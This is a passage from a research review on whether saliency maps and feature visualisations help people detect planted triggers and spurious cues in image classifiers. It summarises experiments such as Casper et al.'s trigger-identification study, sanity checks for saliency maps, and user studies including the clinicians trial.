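| Hidden units, built from waves | 11 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Hidden units, drawn by a small network | 29 | 33 | 10 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| Patch optimised pixel by pixel | 48 | 25 | 18 | 30 |
| Patch optimised through an image generator | 51 | 80 | 12 | 47 |
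| Patches from a retrained generator | 42 | 71 | 13 | 42 |
| Patches of real photographs (SNAFUE) | 29 | 77 | 10 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 81 | 8 | 49 |

Overall, no method helped people identify the right trigger more than half of the time. The three that did best on objects all used an image generator, though one of them, SNAFUE, then replaced the generated patches with real ones. A learned generator may reintroduce correlations from its training photographs, but here it seems to have helped by making the objects recognisable. These three methods also search for something that changes the label when added to an unrelated photograph, so the search itself includes an intervention.

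Averages hide large differences between individual triggers. For the fork, 98 per cent of people chose correctly with patches optimised through a generator, but only 1 per cent did with patches from the retrained generator. In 26 of the 108 combinations of a single method and a trigger, 5 per cent or fewer chose correctly, well below chance. Some of these people probably made a misattribution, because the images resembled one of the wrong options more than the right one. But people could only answer with one of the options, and Casper and colleagues suspect that those who see nothing useful in an image still choose non-randomly. They think this could also explain some scores above chance, such as TABOR's for styles, since its images looked essentially like noise.

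The researchers know what they planted, but when they planted objects, they can't be completely sure what the network learned. Photographs with forks often also show plates and food, so a network that learned to associate "cicada" with forks may have associated it with plates too. Someone who answered "plate" might then be partly right. The pasted pictures avoid this problem because the researchers put them at random positions in unrelated photographs.

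In a separate experiment on ResNet-18, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to find patches that make the network mistake one breed of dog, a redbone, for another, a vizsla. Several of the patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Because these features appeared together, the researchers could not tell by looking which of them mattered, although each patch had passed a test of its effect on the label.

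*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later competition that used the same network. One entry beat the earlier record of 49 per cent, though styles remained very hard to identify. The network also had four secret object triggers. Five teams tried to name them, and two got all four right. Both had compared the network with one that contained no planted triggers. This comparison helps a great deal, but an auditor looking for a shortcut learned from ordinary training data may not have a clean version of the network.

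A natural association can conceal a planted one. The trigger for "punching bag" was a potted plant, but one team answered "boxing gloves". Gloves and punching bags often appear together, so the network may well have learned to use gloves as evidence for that label. If so, the team had found a real influence on the network, but not the planted one. Another team reported that optimising for the highest score tended to hide the triggers behind stronger features the network had learned from ordinary photographs.

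Planted triggers may be easier to find than ordinary shortcuts, because networks tend to learn them strongly. The 2023 researchers also warn that their results rest on only 12 triggers and on multiple-choice questions.

### No direct test of co-occurrence

None of these experiments varied how often the cause and its companion appeared together in the reference photographs. A short search found no experiment that varied this and measured how often people mistook the companion for the cause, though a more thorough search might find one. It is plausible that co-occurrence misleads people, but the evidence is indirect.

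The blurred references in the 2021 experiment come closest to testing this. Blurring removed detail from the surroundings and directed attention to the square that mattered most. People scored about the same with these references as with ordinary photographs, which suggests that distracting backgrounds were not the main difficulty. However, the sharp square was still large enough to contain both an eye and much of a face, and people could make out the general scene through the blur.

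A direct test could start with units for which researchers have already established the driving feature by intervention. Suppose a unit responds to eyes. One group of participants would see reference images in which 95 per cent of the eyes appear with a whole face, and another group would see a set in which 50 per cent do. The researchers would match the two sets on activation so that neither had clearer examples. All participants would then judge which activates the unit more, an eye without the rest of the face or a face with its eyes covered. If co-occurrence causes misattribution, people who saw the 95 per cent set should choose the face more often.

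The experiment would also need units that respond to faces but not to eyes alone. Otherwise, someone who always chose the eye would get a perfect score without learning anything from the references.

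## Do saliency maps mark the spurious cue when a network relies on one?

People can find a shortcut in a saliency map only if the map marks it. To test whether maps do this, researchers need to know what the network relies on. Otherwise, when a map for the label "cow" highlights the grass, they can't tell whether the network relies on the grass or whether it uses the cow and the map is wrong.

A common test, the pointing game, scores saliency maps on how well they cover the object that a person would expect to matter. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, illustrate a flaw in this test with a network trained to recognise baseball bats. If the network relies on the player and the glove, an accurate map will highlight those and get a low score. The test therefore gives low scores to maps that reveal shortcuts, even though finding shortcuts is one of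 the main reasons people use saliency maps.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the spurious cue themselves, as Casper and colleagues did with their triggers. They add a cue, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class, then check that the network uses it, because the network may have learned to classify those images without it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check this with a spurious score:

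score = P(label of x with the cue = j, given that label of x without the cue ≠ j)

Here x is an image without the cue, and j is the class that had the cue in training. Suppose the network puts 400 untagged X-rays in classes other than j, and adding the tag moves 360 of them into j. The score is then 0.90. The researchers call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of their cues, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class.

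A high score shows that the cue can change the label, but the network may also use other evidence. A map that marks both the tag and the bones in a tagged X-ray is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some methods fail an even simpler test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Doing so erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

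Maps from the gradient method and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Nor did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network.

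Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the total by the difference between the two. A bird's outline remained visible in its maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed completely. A viewer could easily have missed the change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. For instance, if an image contains only a digit on a black background, even very different networks may have to respond to the same pixels. A map can also pass the checks because it depends on the network, yet still mark the wrong region.

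### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these images was 97 per cent accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with two masks that represented the correct answer. The first mask gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. For the second, they weighted the first mask by each method's map of the same background without the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

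Similarity to the second mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the researchers concluded that the methods could identify the spurious background. But this mask is a lenient standard because it comes partly from the method being tested. An edge detector could also score well, since it would outline much the same bamboo with or without a dog.

VarGrad scored highest on the second mask but only 0.075 on the first. One other method scored 0.063 on the first mask, and the rest scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when random noise is added to the photograph. Its maps may be dark almost everywhere, which would make them similar to each other but not to a mask that marks the whole background.

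The claim that only the background matters is also questionable. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same dataset and found that it could reach high accuracy from either the animals alone or the backgrounds alone. A correct map might therefore include part of the animal. They add that the background still carries information about the animal after it has been cut out, because the hole is shaped like a dog.

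### Making the cue the only useful evidence

Zhou, Booth and colleagues fixed this by changing the labels as well as the images. They took photographs of two similar bird species, randomly assigned each photograph one of two labels, and then altered every photograph with the first label. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in colour or pixel noise. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time.

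More generally, if the researchers keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, such a network can expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70 of them were more than 95 per cent accurate. These networks must have relied almost entirely on the alteration, and a good map should put nearly all of the importance there:

share = Σ |sᵢ| inside the altered region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

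Here sᵢ is the map's value at pixel i. None of the five methods consistently came close to a share of 1. SHAP, which tries to divide the credit for an output fairly among the pixels, did best. On average, it put 69 per cent of the importance in the altered region when that region covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have put about 40 per cent there.

The methods were also poor at tracking how the networks changed during training. In this experiment, a network could become more accurate only by relying more on the alteration, so the share should have risen with accuracy. It did so most consistently for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but auditors need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

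These results are less encouraging than those of 2020. The main reason is probably that the standard was stricter. Here the researchers knew where the evidence was and did not use the method's own maps to define the right answer.

### Three measures for a hospital tag

A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues measured whether saliency maps mark a spurious cue that a network relies on, whether they also mark cues that the network doesn't use, and whether they indicate the reliance when the cue is not in the image. Marking the cue is useful only if the maps don't also mark unused cues, and the maps would be more useful if they also indicated the reliance when the cue was absent.

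The researchers trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. They planted three cues: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each measure compares two pictures using the structural similarity index (SSIM).

| Measure | First picture | Second picture | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The spurious network's map of an image with the cue | A mask that marks only the cue | The map finds the cue |
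| Cause for concern | The spurious network's map of an image without the cue | The normal network's map of the same image | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | The normal network's map of an image with the cue | The spurious network's map of the same image | The map may suggest a shortcut that isn't there |

An auditor might use Guided Backpropagation on the hand X-rays, where the tag appeared on children in the pre-puberty group. If the auditor first gives the spurious network an X-ray with a tag, the tag should be easy to see, because the map's average similarity to the mask is 0.81, the best of the four methods tested.

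Next, the auditor removes the tag and compares the two networks' maps of the same X-ray. The maps have a similarity of 0.75, so they look much alike even though one network is faulty. An auditor whose X-rays had no tags would probably not suspect the fault.

Finally, the auditor puts the tag back and compares the maps again. They should now differ, because only one network uses the tag, but their similarity is 0.68. To check whether the normal network's map marks the tag, the researchers compared it with the mask and found a similarity of 0.61. A careful auditor could therefore wrongly reject a network that does not use the tag.

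The table gives the results for all four methods on the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal network's map and the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
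| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The high known-signal scores for the tag are less impressive when compared with the fourth row. An auditor needs a clear gap between the map of a network that uses the tag and the map of one that doesn't. For the hand X-rays, the gap ranges from 0.09 to 0.21. For dog breeds it is almost zero, and it reverses with the gradient method, where the normal network's map has a similarity of 0.76 to the mask, compared with 0.71 for the network that relies on the tag.

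The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. As a rule of thumb, the researchers count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so by that standard three of the methods produced different maps for the two networks. But two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. Auditors also usually have only one network, and an untagged X-ray has no tag for a map to highlight. It therefore seems fair for Adebayo and colleagues to conclude that these methods do not reveal an unknown cue.

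All four methods did badly on blur, where the known-signal score did not exceed 0.35 on any of the three datasets. An appendix gives much higher figures, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, with no explanation for the discrepancy. The main text supports the low figures.

### Maps that mark whatever stands out

The false alarms suggest that a tag may be bright in a map simply because it has sharp edges. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) had already found that some methods were more likely than others to assign importance to features that mattered little. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested the extent of this problem.

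Researchers trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the animal. In the third, no pictures had watermarks.

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. For the first group, this chance was 0.92 on test pictures where the watermark predicted the label and 0.79 on test pictures where it didn't. For the second group, it was 0.89 on both kinds of picture.

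The researchers then made maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training accounted for at most 3 per cent. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark.

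In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to discover a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and credited the method with exposing the network's reliance on it. The network may well have relied on the watermark, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map might have looked much the same even if it hadn't.

A map that highlights an irrelevant watermark can be correct. A network may have to process the watermark to ignore it, for example by correcting for the way it lightens a dog's fur. The networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their scores. But a reader will usually take a highlighted watermark to mean that the network treats it as evidence for the label.

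Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each value, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. They did not test Grad-CAM or methods that mask parts of the image, such as RISE, so their results may not apply to those.

### Networks that combine several regions

A real network may use a cue only under certain conditions, such as relying on grass when the cow is hard to see. Kim and colleagues tested this with small black images containing a letter, a large box and a small box in various combinations. The label depended on one object in the simple tasks and on several in the complex ones. In one complex task, the network had to use the letter if the large box was absent, and otherwise check for the small box. The researchers confirmed what each network had learned by testing it on new images that differed in a single object.

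Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its total importance fell on the objects that mattered. On the simple tasks, most methods succeeded on average. The exceptions included the gradient method, which had passed the 2018 sanity checks, and Guided Backpropagation, which did best at finding a known tag in 2022. The difference may come from the scoring, because SSIM measures how alike two pictures look, while Kim and colleagues measured how much of the importance fell on the right objects.

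Every method did worse on the complex tasks. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects in any complex task. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object in the examples shown, whatever the network was using. Adding an irrelevant object shifted importance away from the relevant one, even in the simple tasks, which is consistent with the false alarms in the other studies. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell well below the threshold, even on the simple tasks.

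### What a location leaves out

Even a perfect map shows only where the evidence is. If a network relies on the blur in a background, the map highlights the background. The reader might conclude that the network uses the sky or the bamboo, and replace the backgrounds with others that are just as blurred. The same problem arises if the network relies on a shift in colour or brightness.

Some recent methods try to name the property instead. *From What to How* (2025) attributes an output to features inside CLIP rather than to pixels, and reports a reliance on red backgrounds in melanoma detection. The label "red background" is more useful to a doctor than a bright area around a mole. But the method uses another CLIP model to check what the features mean, and the paper warns that this model may also have learned spurious correlations.

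A map also cannot distinguish a cue from an object in the same place. If a network identifies elephants by their skin texture, a map that covers the elephant is equally consistent with the network using texture or shape. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by overlaying a texture that predicts the label, then testing networks on images where the object and the texture indicate different labels. Further tests suppress either the texture or the object to see how the network responds to the other.

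Finally, a saliency map reveals little about the cue if the image doesn't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that was trained to recognise sheep from images with an artificial patch and learned to rely on the patch. The network misclassified a test image that had no patch, so a Grad-CAM map of that image could not show one. A method that traced the prediction back to the training images and made maps of those did reveal the patch.

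A network's output can also depend on a cue's absence. If a watermark indicates "tern", a network may output "crow" because there is no watermark. The correct map would then highlight the area where a watermark could have been. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that saliency methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Methods that hide parts of the image have particular difficulty detecting absence because they can cover a watermark but cannot add one.

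### Recent benchmarks and newer networks

Several recent methods combine many saliency maps instead of relying on one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained on images of zebras and horses, a varying proportion of which had a watermark that predicted "zebra". The researchers divided the images into 12 kinds of segment and used LRP to rank each kind by average importance. Once about 25 per cent of the images had watermarks, the watermark's average rank was around 2.3, while accuracy had changed by only 3.6 per cent. At the highest proportions, its rank was about 1.5, and the network classified every image without a watermark as a horse.

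The combined maps therefore gave an earlier warning than accuracy did. This seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues, who found that training had little effect on how strongly maps marked a watermark, possibly because their networks still relied largely on the animals while some of the zebra networks used only the watermark. All the zebra test images had watermarks, so the method has not been shown to warn about a cue that is missing.

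*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and comparing the rankings of three networks with a statistical test. The comparison should reduce false alarms, because a block that ranks highly for every network is weak evidence of a shortcut in one of them.

Recent work on vision transformers and on vision-language models, which process images and text together, has mostly tested the networks rather than the maps. *Early Cue Precision* covers several transformers, including DINOv2, and a version of CLIP, but its tests measure reliance on the texture directly. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) proposes a new kind of map for CLIP, made by masking groups of related pixels. The maps score well on standard tests of whether the highlighted regions affect the output,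 but those tests have no planted cue. The paper also examines a benchmark on which CLIP's mistakes had been attributed mainly to backgrounds, and concludes that the causes were often changes in viewpoint or size, or confusion between similar animals.

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in words instead of marking a location, but an explanation that mentions a cue is not enough to establish what produced the answer. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) uses cues that point to a wrong answer and checks whether the model chooses that answer and whether its explanation mentions the cue. In one comparison using everyday photographs, error rates rose for all four models, even though explanations from three of them mentioned a cue more often. A model can also name one cue and omit another that was present.

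## Do people notice a network's reliance on a spurious cue?

A saliency map that marks a spurious cue helps only if the person looking at it notices the cue and concludes that the network relies on it. In some experiments testing whether people do this, the maps helped a lot, and in others people did no better than guessing.

### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. In 47 of them, researchers compared people who had maps with people who didn't. Maps improved performance in 55 per cent of these studies, worsened it in 30 per cent and made no difference in 70 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one study can report several outcomes, such as better performance on some images and worse performance on others.

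Each outcome counts equally in these percentages, whatever its size, so a small benefit in one condition has the same weight as a large benefit in every condition. Müller also included studies regardless of their quality, and only 53 per cent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. The review is therefore better evidence of where maps tend to help than of how much they help.

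Whether saliency maps helped people depended most on the kind of task. The maps helped more often when people answered questions about the network, such as which label it would choose or whether it relied on a flaw in the data, than when they answered questions about the image, such as which species of bird it showed. This may be because someone who can already see the bird gains little from knowing where the network found its evidence.

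Müller found the most consistent evidence that saliency maps help when people had to detect a bug or bias in the network, which includes reliance on a spurious cue. But in one of the reviewed studies, Shen and Huang (2020) found that maps made people worse at predicting a classifier's output when its mistakes came from correlations with the background. In another, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that maps helped people recognise that a network relied on an artefact in the data, but were less helpful for recognising that it did not. People benefited from Grad-CAM, while those who saw Integrated Gradients performed at chance.

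### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known favourable result comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. This method hides different parts of an image, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model that shows which parts mattered most.

The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

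Participants first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, it mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At this stage, more than a third of participants trusted the classifier. A little less than half mentioned snow as a possible cue, though all of them suggested other patterns too. Trust fell substantially after participants saw the explanations. Müller counts the experiment among those in which maps made people more likely to report that the network relied on a bias.

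The experiment shows that people can find a shortcut this way, but the ten predictions had already given them a strong clue. The rule "snow means wolf" fits all ten, while "the classifier recognises the animal" fits only eight. It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the explanations, because the same people answered before and after seeing them, and some might have thought of snow anyway on a second look.

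A more serious limitation is that participants saw only a faulty classifier, so the experiment could not identify anyone who blames the background every time. False alarms can make even a high detection rate much less useful. Suppose that 20 of 100 classifiers rely on the background, and a reader using maps reports the problem in 18 of those 20 but also in 32 of the 80 sound ones. Only 18 of the reader's 50 reports, or 36 per cent, are then correct.

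"Snow" is also an imprecise answer, because the classifier responded to a light background at the bottom of the picture as well. It might have called a husky on pale sand a wolf. Snow and light ground occurred together in the training photographs, and a reader who saw the snow highlighted could not tell which of the two mattered. Participants who named snow knew enough to distrust the classifier, but they would probably have mispredicted its response to some new photographs.

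### Predicting what a biased classifier will do

Asking people to predict the classifier's output is a stricter test, because they have to apply what they have learned to new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did this with 1,150 participants in three scenarios, and found that the usefulness of saliency maps varied widely between scenarios.

Müller describes three scenarios in which the task was the same but participants had to understand something different. In one, they had to discover the classifier's bias. In another, they had to learn how the classifier correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf. In the third, they had to work out why it often confused similar classes, such as two species of fox. Maps helped people with the biased classifier and the leaves, but not with the confused classes.

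Müller suggests that maps failed in the last scenario because they looked almost identical whether the classifier was right or wrong. If a network relies on the fox's face in both cases, people can't tell from a map of the face which species it will predict. With a background cue, the map highlights a different part of the picture from the one people expect, so they can learn a lot from the location alone.

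The researchers also tested maps that highlighted whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. People who saw these maps predicted the classifier's output less accurately than people who saw no map. The real maps therefore didn't help merely by highlighting something.

### Photographs with captions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, got a much less favourable result with an equally visible cue. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written across them. The word always named the object for one network, while for the other three, some or all of the photographs had a random word instead.

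To find out what each network had learned, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. If it still recognised the object, it must have been using the rest of the image. All four networks relied mainly on the image to recognise cabs, even the one whose captions had always been correct. For cucumbers, they sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image.

The researchers then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person maps from one of two networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and the other with captions that were always random. Each person completed six tasks, one for every combination of the three objects and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, from 1 to 10. They also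 rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

People correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important in 52 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With 300 answers, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or more if the answers weren't independent, so the maps might have helped slightly, but they can't have helped much overall. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between image and caption or thought the wrong one mattered more.

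The cabs are a clear example of a false alarm. When the captions had always been correct, people thought the network relied mainly on the caption, but it relied mainly on the image.

Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so confidence was again a poor guide to understanding.

The maps are probably much of the reason people answered wrongly. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not, which would be unlikely if careless reading were the only problem. The captions may have stood out in the maps whether or not the network used them, as the watermarks did in Clark and colleagues' experiments. The experiment tested maps and readers together, so we can't tell from it how well people would have done with accurate maps.

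Kim and colleagues also introduced an alternative called TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV's scores matched what the networks had learned. But they compared these scores directly with the networks' behaviour and did not ask people to interpret them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

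### Recommending a faulty classifier

People can notice that a network relies on a shortcut without rejecting the network because of it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to imagine testing products for a company that sold animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs from four breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. One classifier was sound, and the other four had different faults. One of the faulty classifiers relied on backgrounds. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five classifiers.

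| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the gradient method and SmoothGrad, people rated the classifier that relied on backgrounds two points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, the two classifiers had the same median rating. Some people recommended the classifier that relied on backgrounds, and people overall rejected it less firmly than the other faulty classifiers.

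The reasons people gave suggest that many noticed something wrong. For all three kinds of map, most said this classifier's map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. They may have been unsure whether that was a serious fault, or whether the map was reliable. With the classifier trained on wrong labels, they overwhelmingly based their decision on its predictions. Wrong labels are easier to recognise as a fault than a shortcut, because a network with a shortcut can keep giving correct labels while the usual background is present.

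Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people failed to identify faulty classifiers from the maps. Müller reads the same study as evidence that the maps made people less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend a sound one. The medians support Müller's reading for two of the three methods. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A median of 2 is an improvement on 4, but a company that wants to keep faulty classifiers off the market needs nearly everyone to reject them.

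### Telling people what to look for

Participants in the 2020 study may have had no reason to suspect the background. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge by telling one group about possible spurious cues but not another. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same five-point scale, and explained their decision.

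The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the classifier's predictions. The explanations were a SmoothGrad map, TCAV (which they call a concept activation method), and a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

None of the three methods was effective for people who had not been told about possible cues. Among people who had been told, only concept activation was effective, and only when the cue was visible. The researchers say they were more surprised that the other methods failed in the informed group. They had expected prior knowledge to help more, since a person who has heard about a hospital tag only needs to check whether the map highlights it.

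The measurements in the previous section suggest why this check didn't work with SmoothGrad. For dog breeds, the maps marked a tag about equally whether or not the network relied on it, so even someone who knew to look for the tag could not have used the maps to tell which networks relied on it.

Concept activation has a different limitation, because someone has to think of the concept before testing it. Nobody will collect images of tags and measure their effect unless they already suspect the tag. The method is therefore much less useful for discovering spurious cues than for checking ones an auditor already suspects.

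Müller also counts this study among those in which maps helped, although Adebayo and colleagues, who ran it, conclude that current methods are unreliable for detecting spurious cues. Their conclusion is probably safer for an auditor to act on, because they included a control group and tested the usual auditing situation, in which nobody has told the auditor which cue to look for.

### Clinicians with a biased model

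People often use a network's output to make their own decision without being asked to judge the network. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a biased model in this situation. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

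Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to read descriptions of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline for their accuracy, and six with an AI prediction. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanatory heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

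With the standard model and its explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm.

This randomised trial with trained professionals is strong evidence that adding heatmaps to a biased model's predictions doesn't make the model safe to use. It is weaker evidence about what clinicians noticed, because their task was to diagnose the patient. Some may have found a heatmap odd and still followed the prediction. But if many had recognised the bias and ignored the model, their accuracy should have returned to roughly the baseline.

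The result fits a wider pattern in Müller's review. When people judged images, maps tended to help only if the network was right. When the network was wrong, maps could make them more likely to repeat its mistake. For example, one study found that doctors who saw maps were more likely to diagnose disease in normal images. But when people answered questions about the network, Müller found that maps tended to help more if its prediction was wrong.

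Maps may also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were correct 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

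### Guessing which object a map is about

In all these experiments, people had to infer from a map what a network relied on. A more basic skill is recognising which object a map is about. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with maps from newer models that process images and text together, including CLIP, SigLIP and Stable Diffusion. The user types a prompt such as "dog", and the map should highlight the matching parts of the picture.

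Such maps often highlight the wrong object. For a photograph of a horse and a dog, the prompt "sheep" can produce a map that highlights the animals, although there is no sheep. Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the way the models represent words. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, scaled to a length of 1, and related words have overlapping lists. If the method that makes the map treats these lists linearly, at least approximately, the map for "sheep" contains a faint copy of the map for "dog":

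V_sheep = cos θ × V_dog + V_rest

V_sheep and V_dog are the maps for the two prompts, and V_rest is the part due to what is specific to "sheep". The quantity cos θ measures how much the two lists overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. With an overlap of 0.6, the "sheep" map contains the "dog" map at 60 per cent of its strength. The researchers compared the 1,000 ImageNet labels in pairs and found that the average overlap was 0.59 and no pair had zero overlap.

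They remedy this by removing the overlap before making the map. The user lists other concepts, and the program subtracts from the prompt whatever it shares with them. To test the effect on readers, the researchers chose 50 photographs with at least two objects in each. For each photograph, they mapped two objects that were present and one that was absent, using five methods, with and without the correction, for a total of 1,500 maps.

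Each of 200 participants saw 30 of these maps and one more as an attention check. Without being told the prompt, they chose which of the two objects the model was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence. After seeing the answer, they rated how well the map had helped them understand it.

The correction significantly improved people's accuracy, their confidence and their ratings of the maps. The method used to make the map mattered even more. Setting other factors aside, the reported statistics imply that the choice of method accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and the correction for about 7 per cent. In Müller's review, by contrast, differences between methods had surprisingly little effect. The method may have mattered more here because the task gave participants little information besides the map.

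The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. In the user study, the list of concepts contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one. The program could therefore remove the overlaps most likely to confuse people choosing between those options. An auditor looking for an unknown cue would not know which concepts to list.

The correction could even hide a shortcut. If a model relies on grass to recognise cows, removing what "cow" shares with "grass" might produce a better-looking map that covers only the cow, even though the model still relies on the grass. The user study didn't test for this because it had no model with a known shortcut. It shows that people can read some maps more easily than others, but not that easier maps help them find spurious cues.

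### Visible, suspected and present

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in what the cue was and what people knew about it.

People are more likely to notice a cue they can see as a separate thing. Snow, for example, is easy to recognise and name once a map highlights it, but a background blur is harder to identify when the map shows only its location. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, even concept activation helped people who already knew about the cue only when the cue was visible.

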